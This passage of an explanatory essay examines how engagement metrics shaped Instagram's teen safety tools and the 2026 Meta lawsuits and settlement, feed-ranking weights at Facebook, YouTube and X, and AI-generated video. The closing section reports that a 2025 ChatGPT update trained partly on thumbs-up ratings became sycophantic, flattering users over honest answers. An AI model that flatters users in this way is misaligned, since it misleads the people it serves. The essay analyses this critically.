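
180 × 0.90 = 162 who keep it on

So the 90 percent in the blog post can be accurate even if 99,820 of the 100,000 teenagers never turn on the reminder. Parents who read the post could not have worked this out. In court, Mosseri confirmed that Meta had never disclosed how few teenagers used the feature.

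News reports of the trial give several other figures:

| Figure | What it reportedly measures |
|---|---|
| More than 90% | Teenagers who kept the reminders on after setting them |
| 0.18% | Teenage users who activated the feature in the first half of 2022 |
| Under 0.165% | Teenage users who turned it on and then took a break |
| 1.8% | Teenagers who used it at some point, from a document shown to Mosseri |

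The difference between 0.18 and 1.8 percent is probably not due to a misplaced decimal point. NPR and the AFP story that SBS carried both took the 1.8 percent from an internal document, and the 0.18 percent appears beside targets of a similar size. The two figures may cover different dates or groups of users. By either figure, more than 98 percent of teenagers weren't using it.

According to Christakis, Meta lowered its goal for the first half of 2022 from 0.6 percent of teenagers to 0.25 percent, or one in 400, and then missed it. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reports that Volichenko said at the trial that "our goal was reached" but that it was not ambitious enough. He may have meant a different goal or a later period. A team with a goal of 0.25 percent could succeed at its own review while almost every teenager carried on as before.

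Volichenko's team argued that Instagram should turn the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers and let them switch it off, but leaders refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he testified (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). By core metrics he meant how long and how often people use Meta's products. He told the jury that people at Instagram feared a large drop in these metrics because several levels of managers would have to explain it to their superiors. SBS reports that leaders also refused to turn on Quiet Mode, which silences notifications, by default for younger teenagers.

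Other documents support Volichenko's account, which matters because he is a single former employee who left over a disagreement with the company. Christakis quotes an internal audit from 2022 that described Meta's historical approach as "give people control, but not in a way that hurts metrics". He also quotes a marketing executive who wrote in 2018 that Meta was building such tools for policy or reputation reasons, while "optimizing for business / growth outcomes" in how it implemented them.

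A break reminder works by getting people to use the app less. If time spent is a guardrail metric, the company will reject a reminder that works well and approve one that hardly anyone notices. According to Christakis, TikTok set such a rule explicitly, allowing its screen-time tools to reduce time on the app by at most 5 percent. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) found that, in many cases, fewer than 2 percent of minors adopted the main safety tools at Meta and TikTok, including break reminders and parental controls.

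Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, pointed out that even a tiny percentage meant hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and Volichenko agreed. Stekloff also noted that the reminder would miss a teenager who opened Instagram many times a day for a few minutes. In answer to Stekloff, Volichenko said that Meta's communication about the tool had been accurate. Mosseri testified that the reminders had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and that there were "no silver bullets". In late 2024 Instagram made the reminders the default in its new accounts for teenagers, a change that Mosseri said made the earlier figures "entirely moot". The states' lawyer replied that Meta had made the change only after the states sued in 2023.

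These answers are a reasonable defence of Instagram today. They don't explain why leaders chose the weaker version in 2022, even though Zuckerberg has said, in a deposition Christakis quotes, that "most people just use whatever the default setting or filter is".

Turning a feature on for everyone solves the problem of low uptake, but it doesn't show that the feature works. Meta said in 2025 that 97 percent of users aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions on their accounts. Those users need a parent's consent to remove the restrictions, so the figure partly reflects the trouble of getting it. It also doesn't show how many teenagers dismiss a reminder and keep scrolling. Béjar called Take a Break "designed to fail" because people had to find the setting and could then dismiss the message with a tap.

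Instagram could have tested the reminder in 2022 by turning it on for a random half of younger teenagers. After a few months, it could have compared how much each group used the app after midnight and asked both groups how they were sleeping. If use had fallen and sleep had improved, the reduced time on the app would have been a benefit.

Meta had already run a test of this kind, called Project Daisy, in which it hid the number of likes on posts. According to the Shorenstein Center's *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), engagement and advertising revenue fell, but teenagers cared less about likes and their well-being improved. Instagram released hidden likes in May 2021 as an option users had to turn on. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* adds that Meta expected hiding likes to reduce its advertising revenue by 1 percent, and that the company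 has long called the results inconclusive. So measuring well-being doesn't guarantee that a company will act on the result, especially when the cost is easier to measure than the benefit.

### The verdicts of March 2026

On March 24, 2026, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. In August, in the second phase of the case, the judge ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restrict AI chatbots and display warnings, according to Education Week (2026). The order covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline. Meta said it would appeal. Bracy, in *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*, puts the penalties the court ordered in August at $1 billion, which may include the jury's $375 million.

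The Los Angeles verdict came a day after the one in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The plaintiff, called KGM in court papers, said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that the platforms had worsened her depression and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. Meta and Google argued that her troubles came from a difficult home life and that she had used their platforms to cope. The jury found both companies liable and awarded her $6 million in total. Meta appealed in July (AP, 2026).

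This verdict is about one person with an unusual history. Her lawyer said she had once used Instagram for 16 hours in a day. The verdict helps lawyers in thousands of similar cases judge what a jury may accept, but it can't establish how Instagram affects an average teenager.

### The Oakland trial and the settlement

The trial in Oakland began on August 18. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in June that the states had enough evidence to go to trial, but she had not found that Meta did anything wrong. She would have decided the case, with the jury only advising her. Much of the trial concerned whether Meta had misled the public about its products, so lawyers spent a long time on the blog post about Take a Break.

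The parties settled on August 26, before Zuckerberg testified, so there was no verdict. Meta did not admit wrongdoing. The judge approved the agreement hours after the parties filed it, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. Other reports from that day describe approval as pending.

The reports also give different numbers of states because they count different groups. Of the 29 states that sued together in 2023, four (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) went to trial first. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, a total of 51 attorneys general. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not part of it.

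Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years under the main agreement. A separate Texas deal for more than $1 billion brings the total to about $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Part of the money depends on Meta's competitors. States Newsroom's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) puts the guaranteed amount at $12.7 billion and the conditional amount at $5.3 billion. CyberInsider, citing New Jersey's attorney general, gives a minimum of $12.1 billion. The States Newsroom figures add up to $18 billion, so they probably include Texas, while the lower minimum applies to the $17.1 billion agreement.

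Meta owes the conditional part only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and also make payments. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, write that the two companies would split an amount equal to Meta's, but States Newsroom and Bracy say that each would have to match it.

The main terms for users under 18 are these:

| Term | What Meta must do |
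|---|---|
| Time limit | Stop use after two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Night block | Block most functions from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block |
| Notifications | Silence most of them at night and during school hours |
| Like counts | Hide them |
| Filters | Ban those that imitate cosmetic surgery |
| Feed | Offer one that an algorithm has not personalised |
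| Reports of harmful content | Answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports within six hours |
| Audit | Give an independent auditor access to data, records and staff |
| Research | Set up an independent foundation and share data from users who consent |

Meta must also check users' ages more strictly and stop making misleading statements about its safety features. Break reminders now appear by default every 15 minutes, according to Platformer.

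Most of the terms last ten years, but the time limit and night block last only five unless YouTube and TikTok adopt the same restrictions. If they do, Meta will also reduce its time limit to one hour. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, argued that the whole industry has to take part because teenagers move easily between apps. Meta has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors, but some evidence supports his argument. In the deactivation experiment before the 2020 election, adults who gave up Instagram spent the time they saved on other apps.

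The two-hour limit will affect heavy users most. In TikTok's internal data, which Christakis cites, the median user aged 13 to 17 spent a little over 1.3 hours a day on the app, and the heaviest tenth spent more than 4 hours. If teenagers use Meta's apps in a similar way, the limit would not affect the typical teenager and would at least halve the heaviest tenth's use. New Mexico's limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, is looser.

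The auditor may have trouble finding out what Meta's staff know. According to JURIST, Meta must provide relevant data and records unless they are legally privileged. Volichenko testified that people at Instagram routinely marked documents as privileged if the company would not want the public to see them. He is again the only witness to this in the reports, but if he is right, the auditor could miss the most useful documents. The research foundation may get an unrepresentative sample, because teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse. For example, someone who hides their late-night use from their parents is unlikely to volunteer.

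Civil liberties groups object to the settlement itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says the settlement reduces young people's ability to speak, learn and form communities, and that age checks will collect more personal data from everybody. The midnight limit could cut off teenagers who rely on an online group for support as well as those who are scrolling out of habit. Parents can lift the limit, but that won't help a teenager who can't tell their parents why they need the group.

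The settlement also ended Tennessee's separate trial, but individuals and school districts can continue their lawsuits. Judges and juries in those cases will have to consider how much harm social media causes.

### The scientific dispute

Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that existing research had not shown that social media worsens young people's mental health. Christakis, a paediatrician who wrote his report for the plaintiffs, thinks the research has shown this. Researchers outside the lawsuits also disagree. Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers replied in a review of the book in *Nature* that most of the evidence is correlational, and that teenagers who are already struggling may use social media more or use it differently.

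In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being, a small correlation of about 0.06. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences later concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

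Experiments can rule out the possibility that low mood causes the heavy use, but few involve younger teenagers. In 2024 Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that this average mixes experiments lasting a few days with others lasting weeks, and that the longer ones tend to find that cutting back helps. Their objection is plausible, because someone who has just given up a habit may feel worse before feeling better. But sorting experiments after seeing their results makes it easier to find the expected pattern.

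In the large experiment before the 2020 election, leaving Instagram had an estimated effect of about 0.04 standard deviations in adults. Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025) criticized those who shared this result as evidence that quitting Instagram makes people happier.

Christakis accepts that many studies capture only one point in time and that the effects are modest. He replies that some young people are much more vulnerable than others, so an average can hide serious harm. The arithmetic allows for this. If leaving Instagram improved the mood of 5 percent of people by 0.8 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would be

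0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04

But the average would also be 0.04 if everybody improved by that trivial amount, or if half improved by 0.20 and the other half got worse by 0.12. To support Christakis's view, researchers have to identify the vulnerable people in advance and test whether they benefit more.

Davis and Goldfield (2025) recruited 220 college students who had at least two symptoms of anxiety or depression and asked a randomly chosen group to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks. That group averaged 78 minutes a day, compared with 189 in the control group, and reported less depression, anxiety and fear of missing out. This is good evidence that cutting back can help distressed college students, but weaker evidence about 14-year-olds. The students also knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers. Because the experiment didn't include students without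 symptoms, it can't show that distressed students benefit more than other students.

The average effect on teenagers is probably small, but the effect on a vulnerable minority is uncertain and could be large. Haidt would consider this conclusion too cautious, partly because he thinks social media has changed the social lives of teenagers as a group. An experiment that takes a few people off Instagram while their friends stay on it can't measure such a change.

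### What the targets can establish

Meta's targets for time spent don't help settle this dispute. A library may also want people to borrow 12 percent more books next year, and that wouldn't be evidence that reading is harmful. The targets also don't show that anyone at Meta wanted to hurt teenagers, because an executive who believes that people use Instagram because it is good for them would set the same goals.

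They do help to explain how Meta made decisions. If Volichenko's account is correct, leaders rejected a default break reminder in 2022 because teenagers would have used Instagram less. That reason would have applied whether the lost minutes came from teenagers happily talking to friends or from teenagers who wanted to sleep. If the reminder had mattered only to the 5 percent who were struggling to stop, its average effect on well-being would have been tiny, but it might still have been the most useful thing Instagram did for those teenagers that year. Core metrics would have shown only that teenagers spent less time on the app.

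Volichenko's testimony about the refusal concerned harm to the company's metrics. Inconvenience to users would have been a better reason for leaders to refuse. Interruptions annoy people who don't need them, and some teenagers would have had to go into the settings to turn them off. Instagram could have measured that inconvenience and weighed it against the benefit.

The refusal may have been a mistake even as a commercial decision. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes a 2023 Instagram presentation in which 56 percent of the teenagers surveyed said they had difficulty managing their time on social media. Those who said that it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that helping these teenagers could have kept some of them as users. Instagram would have seen the fall in time spent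 within weeks, but might have taken many months to notice that fewer teenagers were deleting the app.

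## Content quality in feeds and video recommendations

Engagement targets also shape what people see when they open an app. Social networks and video sites have far more material than anyone could look at, so they rank it with software that they have mostly tuned to raise engagement.

### How a ranking formula works

When somebody opens a feed, the ranking system gathers a pool of candidate posts. For each one, it predicts how likely this person is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

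score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(comment) + w₃ · P(share) + ...

Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute about the formula Twitter published in 2023, calls this sum the core of the system, although the system includes much more. Machine learning models estimate the probabilities from records of what people did with earlier posts, and the company chooses the weights.

Take two imaginary posts. One explains how to claim a refund for cancelled school buses, and the other insults parents in the next town. The system predicts that a certain reader will respond like this:

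| Post | Like | Comment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund guide | 12% | 1% | 2% |
| Insult | 4% | 5% | 2% |

If a like counts 1, a comment 1 and a share 5, the guide comes first:

guide: 0.12 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.23

insult: 0.04 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.19

Now the company decides that comments are a sign of real conversation and raises their weight to 30:

guide: 0.12 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.52

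insult: 0.04 × 1 + 0.05 × 30 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.64

Any comment weight above 2 would rank the insult first. The formula adds the same amount for a comment saying "thank you" as for one saying "you should be ashamed".

Formulas can also include negative weights. In August 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published new code for its feed, and Social Media Today lists the weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for reporting it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. Some people wrongly concluded from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to have any effect.

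With X's weights for likes, replies and reposts, the guide scores 0.13 and the insult 0.29. If the system also predicts a 0.1 percent chance that this reader will report the insult, the insult's score drops by 0.234 to about 0.06, and the guide ranks first again. But the insult will still rank first for a reader who enjoys arguments and never reports anyone.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

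In 2017, people were commenting, liking and resharing less on Facebook, and writing fewer original posts. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company quickly drew up a plan that December to rank its News Feed by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018. He said research had found that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but the time they did spend to be more valuable.

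According to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a further reason was that staff feared users might eventually leave altogether, and the company wanted to reverse the decline in comments and original posts. These motives are compatible. One employee said in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." If that were reliably true, Facebook could have protected its users by monitoring engagement.

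Facebook measured its success with a points system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

It then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The change did much of what Facebook wanted. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more daily users. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse.

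Publishers and politicians noticed that the new formula favoured divisive and negative posts. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while articles about animals and self-care struggled. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In April 2019 Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent because of the algorithm. Spanish parties said they tried to attack their opponents less harshly but used what worked.

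Peretti had a grievance, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame Facebook for its own hostility. But Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and the company's own analysis found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Nieman Lab (2021) describes a 2019 outside report that found the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 percent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but this is weaker evidence because the 15 months it covers followed the clashes over Catalan independence.

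Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality of content, proposed removing a boost for posts that people were likely to reshare in long chains. Removing it for political and health information had reduced the spread of false content. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led the work, briefed Zuckerberg on extending the change. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, short for "meaningful social interactions", was a metric Facebook had introduced two years earlier, citing its users' well-being. A possible fall in that metric was now a reason to reject a change meant to improve what those users saw.

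Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but it doesn't address what the company's own researchers had found about the content. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

### The weight of an angry face

The history of the "angry" reaction is a cleaner test of a single weight. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace it through internal documents:

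| Date | Weight of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 |

In 2017, Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like" and so shows a stronger response. By 2019, its data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse and low-quality news. Zuckerberg had once encouraged people to use the angry face to show dislike, although doing so would bring them more of the kind of posts they disliked.

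In 2019, Facebook rejected proposals to lower only the weight for angry reactions. When it finally cut that weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active. People clicked the angry face 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added about 2.1 billion points, roughly 3 percent of what likes added. They were a tiny part of Facebook's engagement but could lift a post that drew few other reactions, which may explain both effects.

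The scoring system weakened other safeguards too. Facebook demoted some suspect posts by halving their scores, but scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, while a few reached a billion, which was enough to put them at the top of the feed even after halving.

### YouTube's move from views to watch time

In 2011 YouTube's recommendation software maximised views. Somebody looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. If it took five clicks to find the footage, YouTube counted five views, so the software scored higher than if it had recommended the footage first and produced one view.

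On March 15, 2012, YouTube began to rank videos by watch time instead of views. Views fell by about 20 percent in a day, but just as many people visited and they watched for longer, as the engineering director Cristos Goodrow recalled in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. One person, who had quit their job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, phoned to say that they could no longer pay the mortgage.

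Measuring watch time reduced the reward for false titles. If a viewer opens four videos they didn't want and leaves each after 15 seconds, those four videos add only one minute of watch time. YouTube also benefited, because longer viewing leaves room for more advertisements.

Video creators adapted within months. YouTube wrote in 2012 that some were shortening their videos, hoping more viewers would reach the end, and others were lengthening theirs to collect more minutes. It advised against both, explaining that it counted how much a video added to the whole viewing session. Edwin Chen, a former engineer at YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, writes in *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values* that watch time led to "longer videos for the sake of longer videos". Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company also blamed watch time for rewarding outlandish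 and offensive videos. By then YouTube was working on a new measure of "quality watch time".

In a 2021 article for YouTube, Goodrow wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. To measure whether viewers value the time they spend, YouTube asks some of them to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people never answer, so a model predicts their ratings, and YouTube checks the predictions against answers it kept out of the training data.

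A predicted rating reflects a video's value to the user better than minutes watched, but it is still a proxy. Somebody who enjoys a video late at night may feel differently the next morning. Ratings also can't establish whether a video is true. Goodrow points out that a person may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so YouTube has human evaluators judge such material and demotes it. His article gives no weights, so outsiders can't tell how much a poor rating counts against an hour of viewing.

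Better content didn't always reduce engagement on YouTube. When the company demoted salacious and tabloid videos, total watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months.

### What Twitter's ranking added

A feed might be full of anger because of the accounts its user follows or because of the algorithm that selects the posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues separated these two causes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The participants rated all the tweets in random order, judging what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

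The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader felt angry | +0.27 |
| Reader felt happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
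| Reader wanted such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-ranking algorithm to those they would have seen without it. But they wanted its political tweets less than the political tweets they would otherwise have seen, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm got people to spend more time on the site.

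Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets that each person said they wanted most. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so people may still choose to see their opponents insulted even when they choose deliberately. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

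The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is different from scrolling past them. The results on hostility and emotion still held up when a language model labeled the tweets instead.

More recent work suggests replies were a large part of the problem. Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about their values in autumn 2024 and compared the answers with their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, but posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but often replied to posts they objected to. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of their interactions, yet the algorithm appeared to learn more from them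 than from more common actions. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) quotes Michael Bernstein, the senior author, saying that platforms misread angry engagement as "a kind of desire for more of that kind of content". The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch.

### Experiments that rerank people's feeds

Researchers have since found a way to change feeds without a platform's permission. Volunteers install a browser extension that intercepts a site's posts and reorders them before they appear.

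*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 users of X in the summer before the 2024 American election. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. After three days with unchanged feeds, one group saw far fewer of these posts for a week and another saw more, each with its own control group. On a 0 to 100 scale of warmth towards the opposing party, people who saw fewer ended up 2.1 points warmer and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. In surveys inside the feed, the first group also reported less anger and sadness, but this effect had gone by the final survey.

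Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, visits, likes or reposts. But with 1,256 people over one week, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss in engagement, which would cost a company as large as X a lot of money.

In a later and much longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over about six months. One moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, another added news from reliable sources, and a third inserted posts that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. Together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by 1.5 points on the same kind of scale.

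Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Outsiders were able to lengthen visits to X while also making them less hostile, which suggests that X had not already tuned its feed to hold people for as long as possible.

However, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The added news and the posts about stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suspect that the news was upsetting, or that the additions pushed out posts people valued. Less hostility between parties may be good for a country without being good for users, so a platform that made reducing polarisation its new target could make its feeds less enjoyable and count the change as a success. The ranking that promoted compassionate posts and demoted insults reduced polarisation without a significant drop in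 reported experience.

These effects are small. In earlier experiments, during the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta gave people chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed them less from sources that shared their politics, and none of these changes measurably affected their political attitudes. The newer experiments selected posts by their content, which may explain the difference. They changed feeds only in desktop browsers, although most people use social media on their phones.

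### How creators respond to the formula

The experiments with browser extensions changed what people saw without affecting what anyone posted. A platform's own A/B tests have the same limitation. If Facebook tries new ranking weights on 1 percent of its users, a political party still writes for the other 99 percent and has no reason to change its posts. The party changes them after the launch, when the new weights apply to everyone and the test is over.

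Suppose a ranking system shows each negative post to twice as many people as each positive one. When half of a party's posts are negative, 67 percent of the views go to negative posts. When the party moves to 80 percent, as the Polish one reportedly did, the figure is

(0.8 × 2) / (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) = 89%

A chronological feed would have gone from 50 percent to 80 percent at the same time. So the gap between the ranked and chronological feeds shrinks from 17 percentage points to 9, even though both have become nastier. As Milli and colleagues point out, an audit like theirs, which compares the two feeds, will underestimate an algorithm's influence if people have already learned to write for it.

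Some people adapt to engagement metrics by gaming them. Until 2020, Facebook counted a comment consisting of a single full stop as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to lift a post in the feed. Facebook could fix that by ignoring one-character comments. It is harder to write a rule against a sincere post that someone made a little angrier because their last angry post did well.

### Mass-produced AI video

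Video generators have changed the economics of this adaptation, because a channel can now make videos for almost nothing. Suppose each cheap video has a 1 percent chance of becoming popular. Someone who posts 200 a month has

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

or an 87 percent chance of at least one success. Someone who makes four videos a month by hand would need a 40 percent chance with each of them to do equally well.

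An automated channel that posts at random loses little when a video fails. In its current advice to creators, YouTube says that it judges each video on fresh data "rather than relying on past results". This is fair to a good channel that tries something new, but it also suits one that posts at random. YouTube adds that frequently posting videos that don't appeal to people can hurt a channel over time, but the owner of an automated channel can start another.

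In 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing tried to measure how common low-quality AI videos, often called "slop", are on YouTube. It opened a new account and judged 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown to be slop. It also examined the 100 most popular channels in each country, about 15,000 in all, and found 278 that published only slop. Together, those channels had more than 63 billion views. Regular users may see much less slop than a new account with no viewing history, though 63 billion views are far too many to have come from new accounts alone. What counts as slop is also partly a matter of taste.

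YouTube mainly restricts mass production rather than AI as such. In July 2025 it clarified that repetitive, mass-produced videos, which it calls "inauthentic content", do not qualify for a share of advertising revenue. This removes one reason to make them, but they can still appear in recommendations. In a January 2026 letter, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised to reduce the spread of low-quality AI videos with the systems it uses against spam and clickbait. He also promoted YouTube's own AI tools, which more than a million channels a day had used in December 2025.

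There is a reasonable case for that combination, since AI can help someone who has a good idea but no camera. If people watch both to the end, watch time can't be used to distinguish that person's video from one of 200 that a script produced overnight. Satisfaction surveys might show a difference if viewers notice one and care about it.

### Do audiences get what they choose?

YouTube tells creators that "the algorithm follows the audience". On this view, complaints about feeds are complaints about what other people choose to watch. Studies cited by Milli and colleagues give this some support, finding that viewers of extreme political channels often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than through recommendations. X users can also switch to a feed of accounts they follow, but many don't.

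Survey answers also deserve some suspicion, because it is easy to tell a researcher that you would like more calm discussion and fewer insults. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people set up feeds according to their own values, and the order of the posts had no correlation with the order in their engagement feeds. This doesn't show which feed they would still be reading a month later. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also distinguished between content that attracts engagement and content that an ideal feed would put first. They cared about the balance of the whole feed too, which people can't express by clicking on a single post.

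The larger difficulty is that a company has to decide which behaviour counts as a choice. Raising the weight of a comment from 1 to 30 moves the insult above the school bus guide, even though both rankings are based on the same behaviour by the same readers.

In July 2026, X raised the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20 when the post came from someone with whom the user shared a mutual follow, so that arguments with strangers counted for relatively less. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that angry replies had been the largest cause of ragebait in people's feeds and that the change reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data and had an interest in the result. If the figure is roughly right, X's weighting of replies had caused most of that ragebait, since users' tastes can hardly have changed so much in a month.

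## Chatbots: user approval and return visits

A social network mostly ranks posts that other people wrote, but a chatbot composes its own replies, so tuning it to please users changes the content itself. A proxy for user value can enter a chatbot at three points: in the reward that shapes its replies during training, in the test used to decide whether to release a new version, and in the business goal that influences what staff test for. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Proxies at all three points played a part, and they could do so without anyone at OpenAI wanting a flattering chatbot.

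### Thumbs-up as a training reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Staff first train a model on examples of good replies. Then they have it write replies to many prompts, score each reply with several reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

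The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". To see how that can happen, let P be the primary reward for a reply, T the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, and w the weight on T:

score = P + w · T

Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a friend and asks who was right. OpenAI's account gives no weights, so these figures are made up:

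| Reply | P | T | Score if w = 0.2 | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the user's share of the blame | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Assures the user they did nothing wrong | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The primary reward is higher for the honest reply in both cases. Once w rises above one third, the primary reward no longer determines the outcome, and training pushes the model towards reassurance. Over many thousands of prompts, this changes how the model responds in general.

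OpenAI called this an early assessment. It had also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, finds the explanation plausible. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), he writes that a model trained on several rewards will improve fastest on whichever is easiest to raise, and that a prediction of thumbs-up is probably easy to raise. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. An outside judge has no personal stake in whether the reply sides with that person.

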